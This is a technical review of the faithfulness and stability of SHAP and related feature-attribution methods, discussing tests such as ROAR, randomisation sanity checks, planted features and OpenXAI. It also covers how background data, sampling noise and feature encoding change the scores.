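Low agreement doesn't show which tool is wrong, because the tools measure different things. An earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), compares the SHAP software's output with exact Shapley values, and Marques-Silva and Huang summarise its results as little to no correlation between the two. That would be a more direct criticism of the software, but the paper's exact values treat all inputs as equally common, while the software averages over the background data it receives. Part of the gap may therefore come from this difference in the value function rather than from poor estimates.

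### Is sufficiency the right test?

Létoffé and colleagues define a SHAP score as misleading if it conflicts with their notion of relevance. Their examples prove that SHAP doesn't measure sufficiency, but not that it should.

In a made-up example, a lender approves applicants who have a high income and no fraud flag. Half of applicants have a high income, and one in a thousand has a flag, independently of income. For an approved applicant, the only minimal sufficient set contains both features, so each gets a corrected score of ½. SHAP gives income about 0.50 and the absence of a flag less than 0.001. An auditor who wants to know every condition for approval needs to know about the flag, but an applicant who asks why they did better than others will find income a more useful answer, since almost nobody has a flag.

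Sufficiency ignores how common each input is. A single exception among a million inputs stops a set from being sufficient, even if the exception is an input that could never occur, such as the child with a driving licence. Checking only real data avoids impossible inputs but weakens the guarantee. For models that predict quantities, relevance also depends on the threshold for counting outputs as the same. In the two-feature example, a threshold of 6 would make all four outputs count as the same, so neither feature would be relevant.

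Database theorists have run into a similar problem in measuring how much each fact in a database contributes to a query's answer. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) argue in *Shapley Revisited* that there is no single valid measure of this contribution. They also find that Shapley values can be hard to interpret when every group of facts is worth either 0 or 1, because these numbers have no natural unit such as dollars. Facts that seem unrelated can also change how two others compare.

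The corrected SHAP scores come from a game of this type. A score of ⅓ means that a feature completes a sufficient set in a third of the possible orders. This is precise, but most users wouldn't think to ask about it. Bienvenu and colleagues instead score a fact by adding up a weight for each minimal sufficient set that contains it, where the weight depends on the set's size. They suggest that an adapted version could also fix some of SHAP's problems, though it would take more computation.

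Létoffé and colleagues call for reassessing the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. Their examples justify this for any paper that took a score of zero as proof that a prediction didn't depend on a feature. The examples matter less for papers that used the scores only to divide up the difference between an output and the average output.

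## Do the scores match what trained models use?

Researchers usually can't check attribution scores directly, because they don't know which features a trained network relies on. Instead they test for results they would expect if the scores were faithful. They delete the features with the highest scores, retrain the model without those features, replace the network's weights with random numbers, or plant a feature that the network has to use. Each of these tests has produced evidence against popular methods, but a faithful method can also do badly on any of them.

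### Deleting the top features

A deletion test removes features from highest score to lowest and records how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the features back in the same order. Both assume that the model's output on a partly blank input shows how much the model used the missing features on the full input.

When a deletion test lowers a network's accuracy, the network may have lost features it needed, or it may be failing because it was not trained on images altered in this way. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that correctly classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%.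 But a new network trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the useful information, so the original network must have failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

Interactions between inputs cause a separate problem. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that the output of 1 OR 1 drops only after both inputs are removed, so the test assigns no importance to the input removed first and the whole drop to the second.

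### Retraining without the top features

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with the unfamiliar images. It scores the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains a new network on the result. ROAR treats a larger fall in accuracy as evidence of a better ranking. They applied it to 18 attribution methods and variants on three photograph datasets, with five training runs per setting. They compared these with a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the network.

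Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than the random ranking. Only two methods clearly beat it. Both compute scores for many noisy copies of the image, then one takes the variance of those scores and the other takes the average of their squares. The study didn't include SHAP or DeepLIFT, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on Deep SHAP with small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

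The retrained network may not use the same features as the original, so these results don't necessarily show that the methods are unfaithful. Suppose a model uses only $x_1$, although $x_2$ would have worked equally well. A faithful explanation gives all the credit to $x_1$. Zhou and colleagues note that when $x_1$ is removed, a new model can use $x_2$ and reach the same accuracy, so the correct explanation would score poorly under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed, which is one reason they test several levels of removal.

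Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration of ROAR shows that it can measure something other than what the model uses. They generated data with 16 features, of which four carried a signal about the label and all 16 contained some of the same random noise. They tested a deliberately bad ranking that put the 12 features without a signal first. Deleting those features from a fitted linear model quickly reduced its accuracy. When they retrained the model after each deletion, as ROAR does, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone. They consider this result a success for ROAR.

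However, the original model could use the 12 features to cancel the noise in the other four. In a simpler case, if $x_1$ is signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the noise alone, the model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal exactly and depends on both features equally. The deletion test detected the original model's real dependence on the 12 features, while ROAR measured which features could be removed from the data without making a retrained model less accurate.

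ROAR results also depend on the shape of the deleted area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated 2026), Song, Cha and Seo deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs, without using any information about the network. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they deleted scattered random pixels and 28% when they deleted one random rectangle.

They then blurred the score maps from several methods before ranking the pixels. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, but it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. It did the same in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a later variant that removes pixels differently. Some improvements were small, and the clearest were on the bird photographs.

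So a method that produces smooth maps has an advantage over one that produces speckled maps, such as Deep SHAP, even if both are equally faithful. But this advantage doesn't explain why gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random pixels, since a random map isn't smooth either.

### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether score maps change when random numbers replace a network's learned weights, as they should if the scores explain what the network has learned. The team randomised several image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

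The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop's maps barely changed when the model's weights changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on whether the comparison used signed or absolute scores. The rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when the scores were signed, but the maps of absolute scores stayed similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. The maps stay similar because both methods multiply by the pixel's value or its distance from the reference, which preserves, for example, the outline of a white digit on black whatever the weights are.

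DeepLIFT also multiplies by the distance between the input and the baseline. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues left out this step in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), and found that the maps from DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP did change when they randomised an image classifier. For a language model that classified film reviews, integrated gradients changed with or without the multiplication. The model represents each word by many numbers, and adding up their scores mostly cancels out any pattern from the input.

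Leaving out the multiplication helps with diagnosis, but the scores then no longer add up to the change in output. A pixel that matches the reference should get zero in both networks, so some resemblance between the maps is not a sign of a fault.

### Why some methods ignore the last layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found a more serious failure in methods that replace the gradient with their own rules for the backward pass. Several of these methods, including one version of LRP, pass back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and multiplying by many such matrices gradually erases the differences between the starting scores.

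For example, suppose each layer has two neurons and sends 60% of a neuron's credit straight back and 40% across to the other. The explanation of one class starts with all the credit on the first neuron, and the explanation of another class starts with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
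| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the two explanations are almost the same, although the classes started with opposite scores. The last layers determine the predicted class, but they have almost no influence on the map.

Sixt and colleagues prove that long chains of non-negative matrices converge in this way under mild conditions. They also measured the effect in three image networks, including ResNet-50, by starting the backward pass from pairs of random vectors. For most methods, the two results ended up with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which equals gradient × input in such networks. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive-only version of LRP gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

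DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it tracks positive and negative contributions and lets negative weights turn one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues blocked that exchange, DeepLIFT converged too. The result shows that DeepLIFT's scores depend on the whole network, which is necessary for faithfulness, but not that the scores are the right size. The problem can't occur in methods that only use the model's outputs, such as KernelSHAP, because they have no backward pass.

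### Criticisms of the randomisation test

Whether a method passes a test comparing trained and random networks can depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a map might reasonably highlight it for both networks. They designed tasks where highlighting everything in the image would be wrong. In one, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backprop's maps focused on the relevant photograph for the trained network but covered both for a random one, so the method passed.

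Noisy maps also score well on the usual measure of similarity. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that a map of pure random noise gets close to the best possible score, because it has no correlation with any other map. Gradients in ReLU networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well.

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising from the top leaves too much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, for example, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, even the outputs stayed correlated with the original ones after the team randomised a layer. These points matter less once the randomisation reaches the lowest layers.

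In a deletion test that replaced patches with blurred copies, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did much better than gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. This may be because most ImageNet photographs show a single object, so a map that outlines the object will mark important pixels even if the map doesn't depend on the layers that classify it. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly suggests that such maps show the input information used in a decision and don't score the inputs.

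These criticisms are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change under randomisation. They don't apply to the comparison of the cat and dog maps, which used one trained network and no randomisation. A map that is nearly identical for two classes can't explain why the network prefers one of them.

### Planting a feature

In a planted-feature test, researchers train a network on data where they control what predicts the label, as Shrikumar and colleagues did with DNA motifs. The hard part is making sure that the network cannot predict the label without the planted feature. An earlier test used images with backgrounds planted behind dogs and birds, but Zhou and colleagues found that a network could classify them accurately from the animals alone. A low score for the background could therefore have been correct.

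To rule this out, they took photographs of similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds' appearance did not predict the label. They then altered only the positively labeled images, by adding a watermark or pixel noise, blurring part of the image, or changing its brightness or hue. A network could do better than chance only by detecting the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy on test images.

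Nearly all the attribution in those networks should fall within the area that the alteration can affect. Zhou and colleagues measured this as the area's share of the total absolute score. SHAP did best of five methods, with an average share of 69%. A random map would get about 40%, because the areas covered 40% of the image on average. SHAP was better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence, although both were equally informative about the label.

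This is strong evidence that a developer looking at a SHAP map could miss an artefact, but weaker evidence that the other 31% of the score was wrong. High accuracy shows how a network behaves on images like those in the dataset, but SHAP also runs the network on images with parts missing, where the birds may affect its output. Random errors in the estimated scores also add to the total, because taking absolute values stops them from cancelling out.

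In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues made the original labels partly informative. They calculated that if the birds alone allow 80% accuracy and the alteration allows 100%, the alteration should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP roughly matched this for watermarks but not for the other alterations. Zhou and colleagues describe the mismatch as inconsistent with Shapley's axioms. But their calculation divides up the network's accuracy, while SHAP divides up its output for one image, and the Shapley values for these two quantities needn't match.

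### OpenXAI

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a public benchmark for tabular data. It includes eight datasets, each with a trained logistic regression and a small trained neural network, and two kinds of faithfulness metric.

For logistic regression, OpenXAI treats the model's weights as the true explanation and checks whether a method ranks the features in the same order. For both types of model, it also measures the prediction gap on important features (PGI):

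$$\text{PGI}(x) = E\bigl[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\bigr]$$

Here $x'$ is the input with a little random noise added to the $k$ highest-scoring features, and the benchmark combines the results for all values of $k$. A higher PGI is better. A companion metric, PGU, adds the noise to the other features, so a lower value is better.

The table gives results for logistic regression on homeowners' credit data and for neural networks on two health datasets.

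| Method | Rank correlation with weights, credit | PGI, credit | PGI, diabetes | PGI, heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.076 | 0.074 | 0.089 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.076 | 0.074 | 0.085 |
| LIME | 0.95 | 0.076 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.046 | 0.070 | 0.079 |
| SHAP | 0.29 | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.073 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.047 |

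The first column is a poor measure of SHAP's faithfulness. Correct SHAP scores for a linear model can rank the features in a different order from its weights, as in the example of the saver's two investments, and OpenXAI would count that as a mistake. Integrated gradients gets a perfect result only because the benchmark skips the step that multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the reference, leaving just the average gradient.

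PGI doesn't assume a true explanation, but it measures how the output responds to small changes, which is what gradients describe. SHAP scores can be a poor guide to those responses, as the recourse experiments showed. SHAP still did clearly better than random scores on both neural networks, so its rankings contained some information about sensitivity. The gradient and LIME are better choices on these models for someone who needs to know about small changes, although the order of the methods can change with the dataset.

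### The internal features of a language model

Researchers also apply attribution methods to features inside a network, such as those found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, each ideally with a recognisable meaning. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested SHAP on such features, using an autoencoder with 32,768 features for the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters.

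The task was to classify sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the sentiment from the autoencoder's features, and used SHAP to explain the probe. One probe was a logistic regression with 76% accuracy, and the other was a small neural network. They then increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They did this for 116 features and calculated rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects:

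| Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, logistic regression | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |

SHAP agreed moderately with the interventions on which features had large effects, but its correlations with the direction of those effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The probe's plain weights predicted the direction fairly well. On the neural network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient × input had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but none of them predicted the direction, so agreement between attribution methods could not replace the interventions.

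The result on direction has a simple arithmetical cause, at least for the logistic regression. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP scores over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe with weight $w_j$, this average is

$$w_j \times (\text{mean of feature } j \text{ in the 2,000 sentences} - \text{its mean in the background data})$$

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference between the means is sampling noise. If a feature averages 0.50 in one sample and 0.48 in the other, swapping the samples reverses the sign of its score. We would therefore expect a correlation near zero even if the probe matched GPT-2 perfectly. The weights don't have this problem, and they directly describe how the probe's output changes when a feature increases.

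Local SHAP scores, which are computed for single sentences, avoid the averaging but did only slightly better. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off active features one at a time in 100 sentences. The correlation between the local scores and the direction of the effects averaged 0.14 for the logistic regression and 0.09 for the neural network.

Part of the remaining gap may arise because SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions measured GPT-2's choice between two words. A probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 doesn't use for that choice. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the analysis with random draws of 20 features, none of the correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The study covers one model, one layer and one task.

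Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP identified the features whose activity had changed with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the probe's weights. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, SHAP's score was only 0.52, close to guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that most of these features are off most of the time, so a feature that the deletion switches off is close to its average value and SHAP gives it a score close to zero.

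## How much do the scores vary when the model stays fixed?

Attribution scores can change even when the model stays fixed, because of a slightly different input, a new sample of background data, different random numbers in the software, or a different encoding of a feature. A different input or encoding can also alter what the model receives, so the change in scores may be correct.

### Three measures of stability

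Suppose four features have scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a small change to the input turns these into 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Researchers mostly use three measures to describe such a change:

- Rank correlation compares the two complete rankings. If $d_i$ is the number of places that feature $i$ moves and there are no ties, Spearman's version is $1 - 6\sum_i d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. In the example it is 0.8.
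- Top-$k$ overlap compares only the $k$ highest-scoring features. The Jaccard index divides the number of features in both top-$k$ lists by the number in at least one. For $k = 2$ the lists share one feature out of three, so the index is ⅓.
- The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in scores per unit change in input, among inputs $x'$ within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}$$

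In the example the scores move by a distance of 0.14. If the input moved by 0.1, the ratio is 1.4.

Each measure has limitations. Rank correlation would also be 0.8 if the two least important features had swapped places, a change few readers would care about. Top-$k$ overlap ignores everything below the cut-off. The Lipschitz estimate describes the worst case and depends on units, so multiplying all the scores by ten makes a method look ten times less stable.

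*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines stability differently. An explanation is stable if the prediction stays the same when a few more features are added to those the explanation selected. This definition is closer to the sufficiency tests of faithfulness than to the measures above.

### Small changes to the input

The best-known early evidence comes from *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017), which used gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule to explain an image classifier's predictions for 512 ImageNet photographs. When the researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three methods. The overall shape of the score maps changed much less. Perturbations designed to change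 the scores had a larger effect. One moved the highest scores in a photograph of a lorry to a cloud above it, although the classifier still recognised the lorry.

Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are broken. A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one input, so the maps from before and after the perturbation can both be correct. If they differ, the network's sensitivity has changed.

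The function that returns the smaller of two numbers shows how this happens. Move the input from (3, 2.99) to (2.99, 3), with zeros as the reference. The output stays at 2.99, but a different number now determines it:

| Method | Scores at (3, 2.99) | Scores at (2.99, 3) | Change per unit of input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 100 |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0 and 2.99 | 2.99 and 0 | 299 |
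| Shapley value | 1.495 and 1.495 | 1.495 and 1.495 | 0 |

The gradient and the Shapley value are both right, since the gradient describes small changes and the Shapley value describes the whole rise from zero. The Shapley value would rank far ahead on the Lipschitz estimate, but the estimate doesn't measure which method describes the function better.

If a model's output changes only gradually between inputs, so do its exact marginal SHAP scores. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Each value $v(S)$ is an average of the model's outputs, so the same limit applies to it. A SHAP score averages differences between two such values, so it can't change by more than $2L$ times the distance. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves guarantees of this kind for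 SHAP and several other methods, using the probability that the model is smooth between nearby inputs.

In early experiments, SHAP and other methods that run the model on altered inputs were generally less stable than gradient methods. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, introduced the local Lipschitz estimate for explanations, which they computed by searching for the nearby input that changed the scores most relative to its distance from the original. LIME and SHAP gave steady scores for a linear classifier, but their scores for a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points.

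There are at least two ways to reconcile this with the guarantee. First, some of the experiments used random forests, whose outputs jump at every split, so no limit $L$ exists. Second, LIME and SHAP usually estimate their scores by random sampling. If two runs on the same input differ by 0.01, and the search compares inputs 0.001 apart, sampling noise alone produces a ratio of about 10.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't, and suggest that this depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic behaviour, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data may want only the features that the model uses consistently.

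Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, take the firmer position that scores should change wherever the model's behaviour changes, even if the predicted class stays the same. Two nearby inputs can belong to the same class but activate different neurons. The paper therefore measures stability by dividing the percentage change in the scores by the change in the input, in the network's internal activations, or in its output before it becomes a class label. In tests on credit, bail and income data, no method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the measures that use activations and outputs.

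These ratios improve on the original one, but they can still mislead. In the example with (3, 2.99), the output doesn't change, so dividing by the change in output would make the gradient look extremely unstable even though it correctly reports a switch. Percentages also exaggerate changes in tiny scores, since a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as 900%.

### When the prediction changes too

A stability test should at least check that the prediction stays the same. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) did this in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* for about 70,000 images, four image classifiers and four attribution methods. They altered each image by rotating it 15 degrees, shifting it 20 pixels, brightening it, adding noise or compressing it, and kept a pair of original and altered images only if the classifier's top class was the same for both. Without this filter, up to 99% of the comparisons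 in some conditions would have been between explanations of different predictions.

That figure reflects the experiment's design more than the behavior of ordinary classifiers. The worst conditions involved CIFAR-10 and COCO, and the team had deliberately not fine-tuned the networks for either dataset. For CIFAR-10, networks trained on large photographs had to sort enlarged 32-pixel images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On ImageNet itself, 63% of the pairs kept their prediction. The exact rates also call for some caution because they are inconsistent. Even if ImageNet had the highest rate reported for each of the five alterations, its average would be only 41%, not 63%.

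The results for the ImageNet pairs that passed the filter were:

| Method | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 100 values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report rank correlation on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no relationship. The table converts it back to the usual scale of −1 to 1, so GradientSHAP's 0.57 becomes 0.14. GradientSHAP did about as badly as integrated gradients, which is unsurprising because it is a related method that uses sampling. Each map has more than 150,000 values, and an overlap of 0.04 means that only about 7 of the top 100 stayed in the top 100.

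Part of this instability comes from the comparison method. When an image rotates, a faithful map should rotate with it, but the benchmark compares the maps position by position without rotating them back. Grad-CAM's lead comes partly from its coarse maps. It scores a grid of only 7 by 7 regions and then enlarges the result, so a small shift barely changes the ranking.

### Another sample of background data

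SHAP averages over background data, so sampling error in that average causes error in its scores. In the linear savings model, the second investment's score of −10,000 is 10 times the saver's 1,000-dollar shortfall from the background average. Suppose that savers' holdings have a standard deviation of 1,500 dollars. With a random background sample of 100 savers, the standard error is 150 dollars for the average and 1,500 for the score. With 1,000 savers, the score's standard error falls to about 470.

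Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, using MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients. They trained a small neural network on 31,442 admissions to predict death in hospital, then explained its predictions for another 13,476 with the SHAP software's version of Deep SHAP. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 admissions, they drew 100 random samples and recomputed all the scores with the same network.

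The scores became steadier as the background grew, roughly as the theory predicts. For age, the variance across the 100 draws, summed over all admissions, fell from 153 with 100 background admissions to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. The scores for the other 20 variables also became steadier, by a factor of 5 to 23 from the smallest background to the largest.

Yuan and colleagues then ranked the variables by their total absolute scores, split each ranking into quarters and compared every pair of the 100 rankings. They measured the overlap of each quarter with the Jaccard index. For exact order, they adapted BLEU, a score from machine translation, to check whether the same variables appeared next to each other in the same order. Both measures run from 0 to 1:

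| Quarter of the ranking | Overlap, 100 | Overlap, 1,000 | Order, 100 | Order, 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most important | 0.903 | 0.936 | 0.478 | 0.657 |
| Second | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.269 | 0.476 |
| Third | 0.832 | 0.911 | 0.360 | 0.624 |
| Least important | 0.950 | 0.993 | 0.619 | 0.818 |

With 100 background admissions, the number that the SHAP documentation suggested, each quarter of the ranking contained fairly stable sets of variables, but the exact order was unstable even with 1,000. Variables in the middle of the ranking moved most on both measures, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more reliable for the most and least important variables.

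Overlap is lower in the middle quarters because a variable can leave them across two borders, but can leave the top or bottom quarter across only one. The figures fit this explanation almost perfectly. With 1,000 background admissions, the second quarter's overlap falls short of 1 by 0.145. Subtracting the top quarter's shortfall of 0.064 leaves 0.081 for exchanges between the two middle quarters. The same calculation with the third and bottom quarters gives 0.089 − 0.007 = 0.082. Middle-ranked variables would therefore look less stable on this measure even if variables crossed every border equally often.

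Two variables next to each other in the ranking are more likely to swap places when the gap between their scores is small compared with the noise. Variables that barely affect the output also have little noise, which probably helps explain why the bottom of the ranking was so steady.

The study covers one dataset and one network, so its figures don't show how much background data another model needs. Yuan and colleagues recommend using as much as computing resources allow, since the computation required grows in proportion to the sample size. Repeating the calculation with a few different background samples would show whether the conclusions depend on which sample is used.

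### Another run on the same input

KernelSHAP and other sampling estimators can return different scores from run to run, even when the input and the background data are fixed. TreeSHAP and DeepLIFT with a fixed reference don't have this problem because they don't sample.

Conti and colleagues treat each feature's score as a distribution over repeated runs and measure how far the distributions of two features overlap. Their distance is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they are completely separate. If both are bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$ and their centres are $\Delta$ apart, the distance is

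$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. They call a ranking $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that are all at least a chosen distance apart. Their usual threshold is 0.9, which requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations.

Suppose two features have average scores of 0.30 and 0.28, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The gap is 2 standard deviations and the distance is 0.81, which is too small. If the errors are independent, about 8% of runs will put the features in the wrong order. Taking four times as many samples halves the standard deviations, raises the distance to 0.98 and cuts the share of wrong orders to about 0.2%. If the true scores are equal, no number of samples will establish an order.

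### Why two studies disagree about SHAP

Two recent studies seem to disagree about how stable SHAP is. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) rate SHAP and LIME as unstable and DeepLIFT as much more robust. Conti and colleagues (2026) find that SHAP's rankings are the most clearly separated of those they compare.

Vascotto and colleagues changed the input. They generated about 100 neighbours of each test point by moving its numerical values roughly 5% of the way towards a typical point from a nearby cluster, and occasionally replacing a category. They discarded neighbours with a different predicted class and averaged the rank correlation between the original scores and those of the remaining neighbours. All three methods explained the same neural network on each dataset:

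| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Bank marketing | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Home-equity credit | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Cancer | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| White wine | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times on each input. They used four other datasets and four types of model, none of them a neural network, and gave SHAP and LIME the same background data and number of samples. For random forests, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's for all the inputs tested from two datasets, and for 96% and 74% of those from the other two. On the first two datasets, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run. With eight features, for example, there are only 254 incomplete groups, so an estimator can evaluate them all instead of sampling at random. The comparison did not include DeepLIFT, which would return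 the same scores every time.

The two results are compatible because a method can give identical scores each time it is run on the same input, yet very different scores for a neighbouring input. Conti and colleagues measured only sampling noise. Vascotto and colleagues measured how much the scores change between neighbours, but sampling noise also affects their results because each neighbour needs a new estimate.

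Noise may well account for much of SHAP's poor result. For a linear model, exact marginal SHAP and DeepLIFT give identical scores if the reference is the average input. A neural network isn't linear, but correlations of 0.17 and 0.98 on the same network are surprisingly far apart for such closely related methods. The cancer and wine data have no categorical columns, so how the methods treat categories can't explain the gap there.

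Vascotto and colleagues don't report which SHAP estimator they used or how many samples it took. Explaining the same input twice would have shown how much of the variation was noise. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, an earlier paper by the same team (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), left out SHAP and LIME because of their known instability, so it doesn't show how much was noise either.

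SHAP has also been comparatively stable when the input changes. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compares three methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes, two simple models whose workings can be inspected directly. SHAP had the best local Lipschitz estimates. LIME appeared to be the least stable of the three, yet its scores were the most accurate.

### Another encoding of the same feature

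Analysts often group ages into ranges or merge rare categories before they explain a model, which can change the scores a lot. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) examine a model that predicts whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. For one person, age had the largest score, 0.99. They then divided the age range into 12 equal intervals and replaced each age with the median of its interval. With the same model, the score fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place.

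This is partly another case of changing the input, because the model now receives a rounded age. Rounding can move someone across a threshold in the model and even reverse the decision. When Hwang and colleagues searched for intervals that would make age look unimportant, the explanations matched the model's original decision for only 89% to 95% of people in the income data. A company could use such intervals to hide a model's reliance on age from an auditor. In other experiments, age's rank moved by as many as 20 places, but the team had retrained the model on the grouped ages, so both the model and the encoding had changed.

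The way a category is encoded can also change the scores, even when the underlying data stay the same. Many datasets store a category as several columns of zeros and ones, such as one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker". Hwang and colleagues add up the scores of these columns to score the whole category, but the total depends on how many columns there are.

Suppose a model returns 1 only for an older person whose "smoker" column is 1 and "non-smoker" column is 0. We explain its output for an older smoker, using a younger non-smoker as the reference. If we treat smoking as one feature, the output rises to 1 only when both smoking and age take the input's values, so each gets ½. If we treat the two columns as separate features, all three features must take the input's values, so each gets ⅓ and smoking gets ⅔ in total. Using separate features also means running the model on people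 who are both smokers and non-smokers, or neither. Treating the columns as one feature avoids these impossible inputs.

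## How much do the scores vary when the model is retrained?

Training a model twice on the same data rarely gives the same model. The random seed sets a neural network's starting weights and often determines which rows and columns each tree in a boosted model can use. Two runs can therefore produce equally accurate models that rely on different features, especially when some features are so strongly correlated (collinear) that a model can use one in place of another.

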